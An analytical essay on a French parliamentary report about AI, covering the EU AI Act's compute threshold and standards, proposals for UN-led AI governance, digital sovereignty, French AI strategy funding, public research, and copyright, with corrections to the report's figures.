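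The best defence of the threshold is that it only decides which models deserve a closer look. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make this case in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute tends to rise with capability and risk, and a regulator can measure it fairly easily, whereas there is no agreed way to measure danger. Heim and Koessler do not think compute alone should determine how the law treats a model. Under the Act it doesn't, because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Whether Bengio's objection matters in practice therefore depends on how readily the Commission uses that power.

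Two other witnesses worried that the Act would put European companies at a disadvantage. Gilles Babinet, co-chair of the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the government on digital policy, said that the Act sets rules before anyone can predict well how AI will affect markets, and that such early rules favour the American giants. His co-chair, the economist Joëlle Tolédano, compared the cost of compliance with the revenue of a young company like Mistral, which earns far less than Google. France and Germany had made much the same argument in 2023, when they held up negotiations over the Act's rules on AI models.

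Fixed costs weigh more on small firms, but the four extra duties apply only to the most capable models, and most start-ups train much smaller ones or build on someone else's. At 2024 prices, training a model with 10^25 operations costs something over ten million dollars in computing alone, so a company that can pay for it can probably afford to test the model too.

Three researchers, Laurence Devillers, Serge Abiteboul and Raja Chatila, saw merit in holding AI companies to standards, including for their models. Narassiguin thought that American firms were happier with European rules than they admitted. According to OPECST's minutes, she said that companies could point to the rules to show customers that they were controlling their risks, as they had with the GDPR, the EU's 2016 law on personal data.

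The rapporteurs disagreed about European regulation. When the senator Anne-Catherine Loisier warned against regulating a technology too early, Sabatou replied that early regulation handicapped French companies, and that the EU was not necessarily the right level at which to regulate. Later in the meeting he said that the law should regulate the uses of a technology and never the technology directly. For deepfakes, for example, he wondered whether watermarks were enough or whether the law should threaten penalties for people who spread deepfakes. Narassiguin defended a European framework for safety and risk management, as long as it was flexible, because companies adapt to EU rules to sell in the EU.

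Deepfakes suit Sabatou's argument well, because the harm comes from what a person does with the tool. His rule works less well for a general model that can help someone write malicious software or work with a dangerous pathogen. A user who does this is already breaking the law and may be impossible to find. Only the developer can test the model before release and secure its parameters against theft, which is roughly what the four duties require.

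### Who writes the technical standards

Technical standards will determine much of what the Act requires in practice. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust, for instance, and a standard sets out how to check this. Companies that follow the ten planned "harmonised" standards will be presumed to comply with the law. The rapporteurs link these standards to the rules on models, but the Commission requested them for high-risk systems, which fall under the rules on uses.

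Two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. Its vice-chair, Patrick Bezombes, who represents the French standards association Afnor, gave the rapporteurs their main argument for standards. He said companies like Airbus, Alstom and the reactor builder Framatome follow strict standards because one serious failure could ruin them, while digital companies are used to releasing flawed products and fixing them later with updates. He disagreed that standards only burden small firms, because a bad enough failure destroys trust in everyone's products, as accidents with self-driving cars have shown.

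He also told them that the delegates of many member states work for large foreign technology groups, mostly American and sometimes Chinese, and push for lighter standards. The rapporteurs call the list of these ties he gave them illuminating but do not reproduce it, so readers cannot judge how serious the problem is. Recommendation 15, which closely follows his advice, asks France to involve Afnor more, and above all Cofrac, the body that accredits certifiers, which had taken little interest in the work. It also asks the government to maintain or increase funding for standards bodies and to press its European partners to stop relying on experts from non-European companies, a practice the rapporteurs consider "not acceptable".

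Bezombes's own organisation would gain from this recommendation, but the concern is reasonable. A standard that gives a presumption of compliance works partly like a law, yet no parliament votes on it. Excluding foreign companies altogether would lose expertise, however, since they build most of the strongest systems and know best how these fail. A public register of delegates' employers would reveal the hidden influence and keep the expertise.

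### From the timetable to the delays

Sabatou and colleagues are scathing about the Act's institutions, which they call a "polysynody", after the councils that replaced ministers in France from 1715 to 1718. The Act adds a board of member states, an advisory forum and a scientific panel to the Commission's AI Office, which has five units. The rapporteurs think the Commission's existing department would have been enough. They say that *usine à gaz* (literally a gasworks, meaning a hopelessly convoluted contraption) would be a euphemism for the timetable, which runs from 2024 to 2031. Their table mistakenly places 1 December 2028 nine months before 1 August 2029; the gap is eight months.

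The timetable is less of a burden on companies than it looks, because most of the dates after 2027 are reviews by the Commission or extra time for older systems. The rapporteurs do not call for repealing or amending the Act, and they propose the EU's work as a model for the world.

The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. A code of practice, published ten weeks late on 10 July 2025, sets out how providers can meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

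The rules on high-risk uses are much further behind. They were due in August 2026, but CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline for the standards, April 2025, and the first draft standard went out for public comment only that October. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of simplifications. In May 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the rules to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. They also agreed to ban AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which is close to what Sabatou wanted for deepfakes.

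The rules on models, which France had resisted and the witnesses had criticised most, are in force. Sabatou preferred rules on uses, but most of those are not yet in force. The rapporteurs were right to say that governments and the Commission were neglecting standards, since the Commission's main reason for the delay was that the standards were missing.

Two directives on liability were meant to complete the Act by helping people harmed by AI. Under the first, victims of a defective product, which can now be software, must prove the defect, the damage and the link between the two, but not that the maker was at fault. The EU adopted this directive in October 2024 and published it ten days before the rapporteurs' vote, though the report describes it as a draft still under discussion. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The second directive would have let courts order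 a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system, and presume negligence if it refused. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was abandoning this proposal.

### Regulation at every stage

In Recommendation 3, the rapporteurs ask the Paris summit to begin a worldwide, "multidimensional" regulation of AI, drawing on the EU and above all on the OECD. The OECD's framework for classifying AI divides a system into four parts: the context in which people use it, the input data, the model, and the tasks and outputs. The OECD's 2022 version has five parts because it separates the effects on people and the planet from the economic context. The rapporteurs give the example of a bank or an insurer. The context is sensitive because a decision can change a customer's life. The inputs may include bank statements or health records. If the model follows written rules, the company can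 explain its decision, but this is much harder with a neural network, and the customer may receive an output that nobody can justify.

The framework is a good checklist for a regulator. It doesn't say what to forbid, though, and the OECD's accompanying principles, which date from 2019, bind nobody. They are also hard to turn into tests. The OECD has collected 104 measures for judging AI systems, and the rapporteurs report how these divide among its objectives, with some measures serving more than one:

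| Objective | Measures |
|---|---|
| Performance | 78 |
| Fairness | 20 |
| Transparency and explainability | 11 |
| Robustness and digital security | 7 |
| Safety | 1 |
| Privacy and data governance | 1 |
| Human well-being | 0 |
| Accountability | 0 |

A regulator could therefore assess a system's performance fairly well but would have almost no tools to assess its safety. The rapporteurs point out this imbalance, but their recommendation does not include correcting it.

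Recommendation 3 also conflicts with what Sabatou told the Office. The recommendation is that regulators should pay specific attention to the design, training, tuning and use of models. That amounts to regulating the technology as well as its uses, which is much closer to the AI Act as amended by Parliament and the Council than to the Commission's 2021 proposal.

### One agency for the world

The rapporteurs count about ten projects for the world governance of AI and consider that too many. Their list includes the UN, Unesco, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe, the BRICS group of emerging powers, China and the World Economic Forum. In Recommendation 2, they propose putting world governance under the UN alone, because they see it as the only organisation with full multilateral legitimacy. They want a new specialised agency, with tasks ranging from coordinating regulation to narrowing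 the digital divide between rich and poor countries.

The rapporteurs' strongest argument for a single world body is legitimacy. The G7 represents seven rich countries, and most countries are not members of the OECD either. Their argument that existing bodies overlap is weaker, because many of these bodies do different things. The Council of Europe, for example, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI, which it opened for signature in September 2024. (The rapporteurs give it 48 member states, but it has had 46 since it expelled Russia in 2022.) The treaty protects human rights and democracy, but after pressure from the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, it lets each country either apply it directly to private companies or take "other measures". A UN agency would face the same objections from the same governments, and would have to deal with other governments too.

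Some of the overlap was also disappearing without a new agency. The EU and the United States dropped their joint code of conduct for companies because the G7 was already writing one. The Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had launched, combined its work with the OECD's in 2024.

The rapporteurs present their agency as one of the options researchers have proposed, citing a 2023 paper by Lewis Ho and colleagues. But that paper describes four separate institutions: one to build scientific consensus, one to set and monitor standards, one to spread access to advanced AI, and one to do safety research. These tasks can conflict. An agency meant to spread powerful AI to poorer countries might be reluctant to declare a model too dangerous to share.

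Piednoir asked the rapporteurs whether the plan was realistic, how long it would take and what shape it would have. Chaize answered that they hoped to use the February summit to make progress. Narassiguin conceded that there would be no binding framework in the short term, because the interests of China and the United States conflict. She thought that even non-binding standards helped, and that Europe could continue with its own rules in the meantime. A UN official had told the rapporteurs during their visit to the United States that the UN was not yet at the stage of building such a body.

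The UN has since taken smaller steps. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, both of which UN members had agreed to in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The Assembly planned the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026, and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, although the United States voted against. The panel assesses evidence, but neither it nor the dialogue can make rules.

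China and the United States have moved further from the rapporteurs' plan. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which would add another body to those that already exist. Two months later the American representative told the UN Security Council that his country rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the agreement.

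## Digital sovereignty, public research and French AI policy

When Sabatou presented the recommendations for France, he said that number 6, on a self-sufficient industry along the whole value chain, seemed to him the most important. Sabatou and colleagues use "digital sovereignty" to mean control of every layer of the technology, even if the result is worse than the American product, and they write that a good AI at home is better than a very good one abroad.

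### The case for the whole chain

The rapporteurs fear that France will become a "digital colony", a phrase the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly used in 2013. Such a colony buys its technology from a foreign power that sees it only as a market. American companies dominate AI, and the American firm Nvidia designs the processors that nearly all of them need. Factories in Taiwan, within reach of the Chinese army, make two thirds of the world's chips and over 90 per cent of the most powerful. In 2022 the United States barred even foreign companies from supplying China with chip equipment containing American technology, and it later stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. A government that controls one stage of the chain can therefore cut off a rival, and Europe has no guarantee that it will never be cut off itself.

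Europe has little to bargain with. The report cites figures from the consultancy McKinsey that put European companies' market share below 5 per cent in raw materials, processor design, chip manufacturing, cloud computing and supercomputers. European companies are still competitive in models, applications and services, but they lead only in the machines that etch chips, thanks to ASML. Although ASML dominates its market, Washington was still able to restrict its sales, which weakens the case for the rapporteurs' plan. Leading in one segment gives Europe some leverage, but independence would require control of all the suppliers behind every segment, which not even the United States has.

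Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 69 times the 1,456 that Jean Zay was to have. Measured the same way, Colossus was nearly 50 times as fast as the enlarged Jean Zay. The speeds the rapporteurs quote, 3.4 exaflops (3,400 petaflops) and 125.9 petaflops, give a ratio of only 27 to one because they are measured differently. The figure for Colossus assumes 34 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) per chip, while the 89 petaflops to be added to Jean Zay work out at 61 teraflops per new chip. Nvidia publishes two speeds for the H100, with and without its special units for multiplying matrices, and the rapporteurs seem to have used one for each machine.

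Musk also planned to double it to 200,000 chips, which would cost between 6 and 14 billion dollars at the prices the rapporteurs give. In *AI* (2024), the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a government-appointed panel led by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion, proposed spending 7.7 billion euros over five years on a European chip industry. This was the most expensive of its 25 proposals, and it would cost about as much as one American company's order for processors.

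The commission wanted France to invest heavily, but it called self-sufficiency an illusion. It recommended using AI systems from any country while building up a European supply. The rapporteurs partly agree, accepting that France must rely on the world market in the short term. They hope to develop the missing industries later, "sheltered" from that market, but they give no cost, date or order of priority. It is hard to see how a sheltered European chipmaker would catch up with Nvidia, which can spread its research costs over customers worldwide.

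### French industry or European niches

The wording "French or European" in recommendation 6 leaves unresolved a disagreement that Narassiguin and Sabatou voiced on the day of the vote. According to OPECST's minutes, Narassiguin thought sovereignty made more sense at European level, with France as strong as possible within it. She said the Americans were too far ahead in some areas and France should look for niches, as the Dutch had done. She suggested low-energy processors, data storage, and small specialised systems for fields such as health. Sabatou wanted to do as much as possible in France, which he said had invented the TGV and built excellent nuclear power stations.

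The nuclear example does little to support his case. Framatome built the first reactors of today's French fleet under licence from the American company Westinghouse, and only gradually made the design its own. France became independent by starting from foreign technology, which is closer to what the AI commission proposed than to a sheltered industry. Narassiguin's plan to focus on niches is more realistic, and ASML is good evidence for it, but a country that excels in one niche still has to buy everything else.

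Sabatou wanted European cooperation on some projects and cited Airbus as proof that it could work, but Narassiguin thought AI moved too fast for an "Airbus of AI". Recommendation 4 asks France to use the Paris summit to announce a joint programme with at least Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain. A group of five could move faster than all 27 EU members, and the rapporteurs say these countries have similar views on ethics, work and support for small firms. They don't give a budget or say what the programme would build.

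No such programme came out of the summit. In October 2025 the European Commission approved a consortium of France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands to develop shared open-source software, but governments had been preparing it since 2022 and it is not specifically about AI.

### Foreign money and Mistral

At the summit, President Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in AI in France, mostly private money for data centres. The United Arab Emirates promised between 30 and 50 billion of this and the Canadian fund Brookfield 20 billion, so together they could account for nearly two thirds. AASSDN's *Souveraineté quand la France finance sa dépendance numérique*, an opinion piece from an association of former French intelligence officers, objects that foreign capital will own most of what is built. Data centres in France come under French law, use French electricity and create some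 jobs, but with foreign owners and Nvidia processors they do not give France the control the rapporteurs asked for. The pledges came too soon after the Office's vote to have resulted from it.

The European Union promised to mobilise 200 billion euros, of which only 50 billion was to be public money. After the summit, members of the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee raised the 200 billion figure when they asked how the government would follow up the commitments.

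France is sharing the cost and use of its next large public supercomputer, Alice Recoque, with European partners. In November 2025 the EU's supercomputing body ordered it from Eviden, a subsidiary of the French company Atos, and the American chipmaker AMD. Atos had nearly collapsed under its debts, and Piednoir had asked the rapporteurs about this "disaster". In July 2025 the French state agreed to buy Atos's supercomputer business for about 400 million euros. France will therefore own a company that assembles such machines, but will still depend on American processors for most of their computing power.

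Mistral, which former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023, is the French company best known for its AI models. Narassiguin told the Office that Mistral had slipped in the international rankings. Sabatou was more worried that foreign investors, whose share grew with each funding round, might eventually control it. He wanted a sovereign technology fund financed by household savings, as *Livret A* savings accounts finance social housing.

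In September 2025 ASML, the one European company that leads a segment of the chain, invested 1.3 billion euros in Mistral, the best-known European maker of models. It became Mistral's largest shareholder, with about 11 per cent. This is the kind of European solution Narassiguin had in mind, although it came from a commercial decision, not public policy. It doesn't fully answer Sabatou's worry, because American funds and Nvidia also own shares in Mistral.

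Parliament has since examined the state's own digital dependence too. In October 2025 the Cour des comptes, the audit court, reported on how far the government controls the digital technology it uses, and an Assemblée nationale commission of inquiry later questioned the auditors under oath.

### A strategy without a pilot

"ChatGPT, et après ?" criticises the government's AI strategy more harshly than anything else. President Hollande's government launched the France IA plan in January 2017. His successor, Macron, dropped it and announced his own 1.5 billion euro strategy in March 2018, after a report by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani. Macron's strategy paid for four research institutes, university chairs, doctorates and the Jean Zay supercomputer.

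In recommendation 7, the rapporteurs say France's AI strategy lacks objectives, governance and monitoring. They exaggerate the lack of objectives, since they report elsewhere that Macron wanted France among the top five countries in AI and later aimed to raise the number of people trained each year from 40,000 to 100,000. Their criticism of the governance is better founded. The national coordinator for AI had a tiny team inside a department of the economy ministry and no real authority over other ministries. Three people held the post between 2018 and 2024, and it was vacant for about four months in 2019–2020 and six in 2022. Recommendation 8 would move the coordinator to the prime minister's office.

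Much of this comes from an audit that the Cour des comptes published in April 2023. The auditors found that France ranked tenth in the world for AI publications in 2021, but 44th of 47 countries relative to the size of its economy. They approved of the new institutes but considered their funding insecure, and they criticised the state for scattering its money. The rapporteurs summarise the audit inconsistently. In the report, they conclude that the strategy mainly kept France from falling further behind, but Sabatou told the Office that France had gone on falling behind since 2018.

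The Cour des comptes returned to the subject in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) and confirmed the criticism of the strategy's management. Over twenty bodies had helped to run the first phase, and officials had great difficulty reconstructing what it had cost. The second phase began without an evaluation of the first. Its budget of 1.1 billion euros was a third lower than announced, and by June 2025 the state had used only 35 per cent of it.

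The Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), which relaunched the strategy, says that France has invested over 2.5 billion euros since 2018. That is close to the roughly 2.6 billion the state planned to spend over the two phases, but the state committed less than 1.3 billion in the first and had used about 0.4 billion in the second. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the minister for AI, the deputy Antoine Valentin contrasted the 109 billion euros announced at the summit with the auditors' findings.

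However, the auditors were much more positive about the results than the rapporteurs were. They counted more than 1,000 French AI start-ups, twice as many as in 2021, and noted that France had risen from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index in a year. Such a rapid rise is probably partly due to how the index is calculated, but the auditors also ranked France ahead of its European competitors in generative AI.

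The rapporteurs' attack on the "Start-up Nation" looks one-sided. Macron used the phrase for his policy of promoting young technology companies, which the state-backed French Tech network supports. The internet entrepreneur Tariq Krim argued the rapporteurs' side in a 2024 essay, writing that the policy had produced a few highly valued companies with no future except a sale to Americans, while small firms in free software, cloud computing and cybersecurity went without help. It is fair to criticise the neglect of ordinary firms, and the auditors agreed that support for businesses adopting AI had been very modest. But Mistral is a start-up too, and all the rapporteurs who spoke about it wanted the state to support it.

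In recommendation 12, the rapporteurs propose a network of regional centres to bring together universities, laboratories and businesses of every kind. Their model is the Dutch NL AI Coalition, which has seven regional centres and 18 working groups. In July 2025 the government launched the "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI") plan, which aims for 80 per cent of small and medium-sized firms to use AI by 2030. The rapporteurs had found that the policy lacked measurable targets of this kind, but there is no evidence that they inspired the plan.

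The Cour des comptes asked for a general secretariat for AI to strengthen coordination between ministries, which is close to recommendation 8. It was following up its own 2023 audit, so the request did not result from the rapporteurs' work. The rapporteurs had relied on the same audit, so the request does not independently confirm their recommendation.

### Public research

In recommendation 14, Sabatou and colleagues ask the state to support public research more generously and across a variety of technologies, so that support does not all go to the Transformer. Companies already spend billions on Transformers, so a public laboratory can add more by exploring what companies neglect. However, the rapporteurs' list of other directions is muddled. Symbolic AI and world models are real alternatives, but "mixture of experts", which activates only some parts of a network for each token, is usually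 a way of building a larger Transformer, and retrieval-augmented generation connects an existing language model to a database. France also needs researchers who know Transformers well, if only to test widely used models.

Jean Ponce, a computer vision specialist, told OPECST in April 2026 that the rapporteurs were wrong to say that private companies dominated AI research. In his view, this was true of language models, which need enormous computing power, but not of vision or robotics. He argued that the next breakthroughs would depend on public research because industry does not work for the long term. However, his two examples of past breakthroughs, the Transformer and the convolutional networks that Yann LeCun developed at AT&T, both came from company laboratories.

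Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria gave two better examples. An Inria team in Sophia Antipolis invented Gaussian splatting, a way to render 3D scenes, which displaced a method from Google. Another team's weather models matched those of Google and Huawei with far fewer resources. Gerbeau also warned about a newer form of dependence, in which scientists write their papers with tools such as OpenAI's Prism, giving the company access to unfinished research. Inria's programme agency has started work on alternatives.

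Recommendation 6 includes a call to stop the brain drain, and the rapporteurs say nothing had been done about it. Gerbeau said that departures had peaked around 2018 and had recently begun to reverse. He gave no figures, and his institute benefits from appearing attractive, but if he is right, the trend had turned well before the rapporteurs wrote. The state has also expanded the four original institutes into a network of nine research centres. Macron announced the 400 million euros for them in May 2024, six months before the Office voted.

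Recommendation 13 is cheaper and more precise. It is to renew the Confiance.ai programme, which ended in 2024, or replace it quickly. The programme brought laboratories together with companies in energy, defence, transport and manufacturing to develop methods for building AI reliable enough for critical equipment. It cost 45 million euros over four years, of which the state paid 15 million, or 3.75 million a year.

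To show how little this is, the rapporteurs compare it with the 37 billion euros that they say the AI commission proposed, and arrive at 1 per cent. Both numbers are wrong. A share of 3.75 million in 37 billion is about 0.01 per cent. And the commission proposed 27 billion, as the rapporteurs' own table shows and as Sabatou told the Office. The individual items in the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's table add up to 27.4 billion over five years, or about 5.5 billion a year. The right comparison is therefore:

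3.75 million ÷ 5.5 billion ≈ 0.07 per cent

The correction strengthens the rapporteurs' case, because the programme cost even less in relative terms than they thought. Their evidence that it worked is weaker. They support their claim that it was effective only by citing the programme's own website, and the expert they heard on the subject, Bertrand Braunschweig, was its scientific coordinator.

The European Trustworthy AI Association now maintains and promotes the methods that Confiance.ai developed, but it is not the state-funded renewal of the programme that the rapporteurs wanted.

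### Training, language and copyright

Recommendation 9, on training, follows Finland's example. In 2018 the University of Helsinki and a Finnish company launched Elements of AI, a free online course, aiming to teach the basics to 1 per cent of the population. Narassiguin warned that pupils who lean on AI too early may learn less. Recommendation 10 is to provide continuing training for workers and to study AI's effects on jobs and inequality regularly. Recommendation 11 is to hold a national dialogue, which might include a large conference.

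The Cour des comptes later confirmed that France had done little to provide AI training. In the first phase of its strategy, France set aside 128 million euros for AI courses in higher education below doctoral level but spent none of it. By late 2025 it had still not caught up in initial or continuing training. The education minister, Élisabeth Borne, announced short online AI courses for some secondary pupils in February 2025, but these fell far short of the general programme the rapporteurs wanted.

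Recommendation 16 concerns the French language. Models trained mostly on English text may reproduce American references and habits of thought in French, so the rapporteurs want datasets from French-speaking cultures, with a share for regional languages such as Breton and Occitan. They also want "sovereign control" over the archives of the national library and the national audiovisual institute. The two aims can conflict, because a foreign company that trains on the archives may produce better French, but strict control would keep the archives out of the models that most French people use.

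The example to follow here is Spain, which in 2022 assigned a billion euros to the "new economy of language", part of it for AI. The money was meant to fund text collections and a language model in Spanish, with provision for Catalan, Basque and Galician. Spain released its first public models, called ALIA, in January 2025. The French AI commission had suggested 35 million euros for a platform connecting developers with the owners of cultural data. France already hosts a European consortium for language data, created in February 2024, at Villers-Cotterêts.

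In recommendation 17, the rapporteurs call for a copyright reform that would protect both the authors whose works train the models and the people who create with AI. They leave open how to balance the interests of authors and developers. They suggest a debate on neighbouring rights, which already let press publishers claim payment from online platforms, and refer to 33 proposals by two deputies without choosing among them. They also put some hope in machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of particular works from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Unlearning is a weak basis for a law, because it is very hard to verify that a work's influence has been removed.

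European law lets authors refuse the use of their works for commercial training, but they can rarely prove that a company used a particular book. In December 2025 a group of senators proposed a bill under which courts would presume that a developer had used a work if there were signs of it, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. The bill grew out of an inquiry into AI and creative work by the Senate's culture committee. A deputy had already tabled a bill on AI and copyright in September 2023, before the Office named its rapporteurs. At the Office's hearing in April 2026, Piednoir mentioned that the culture committee had discussed copyright and AI training the day before.
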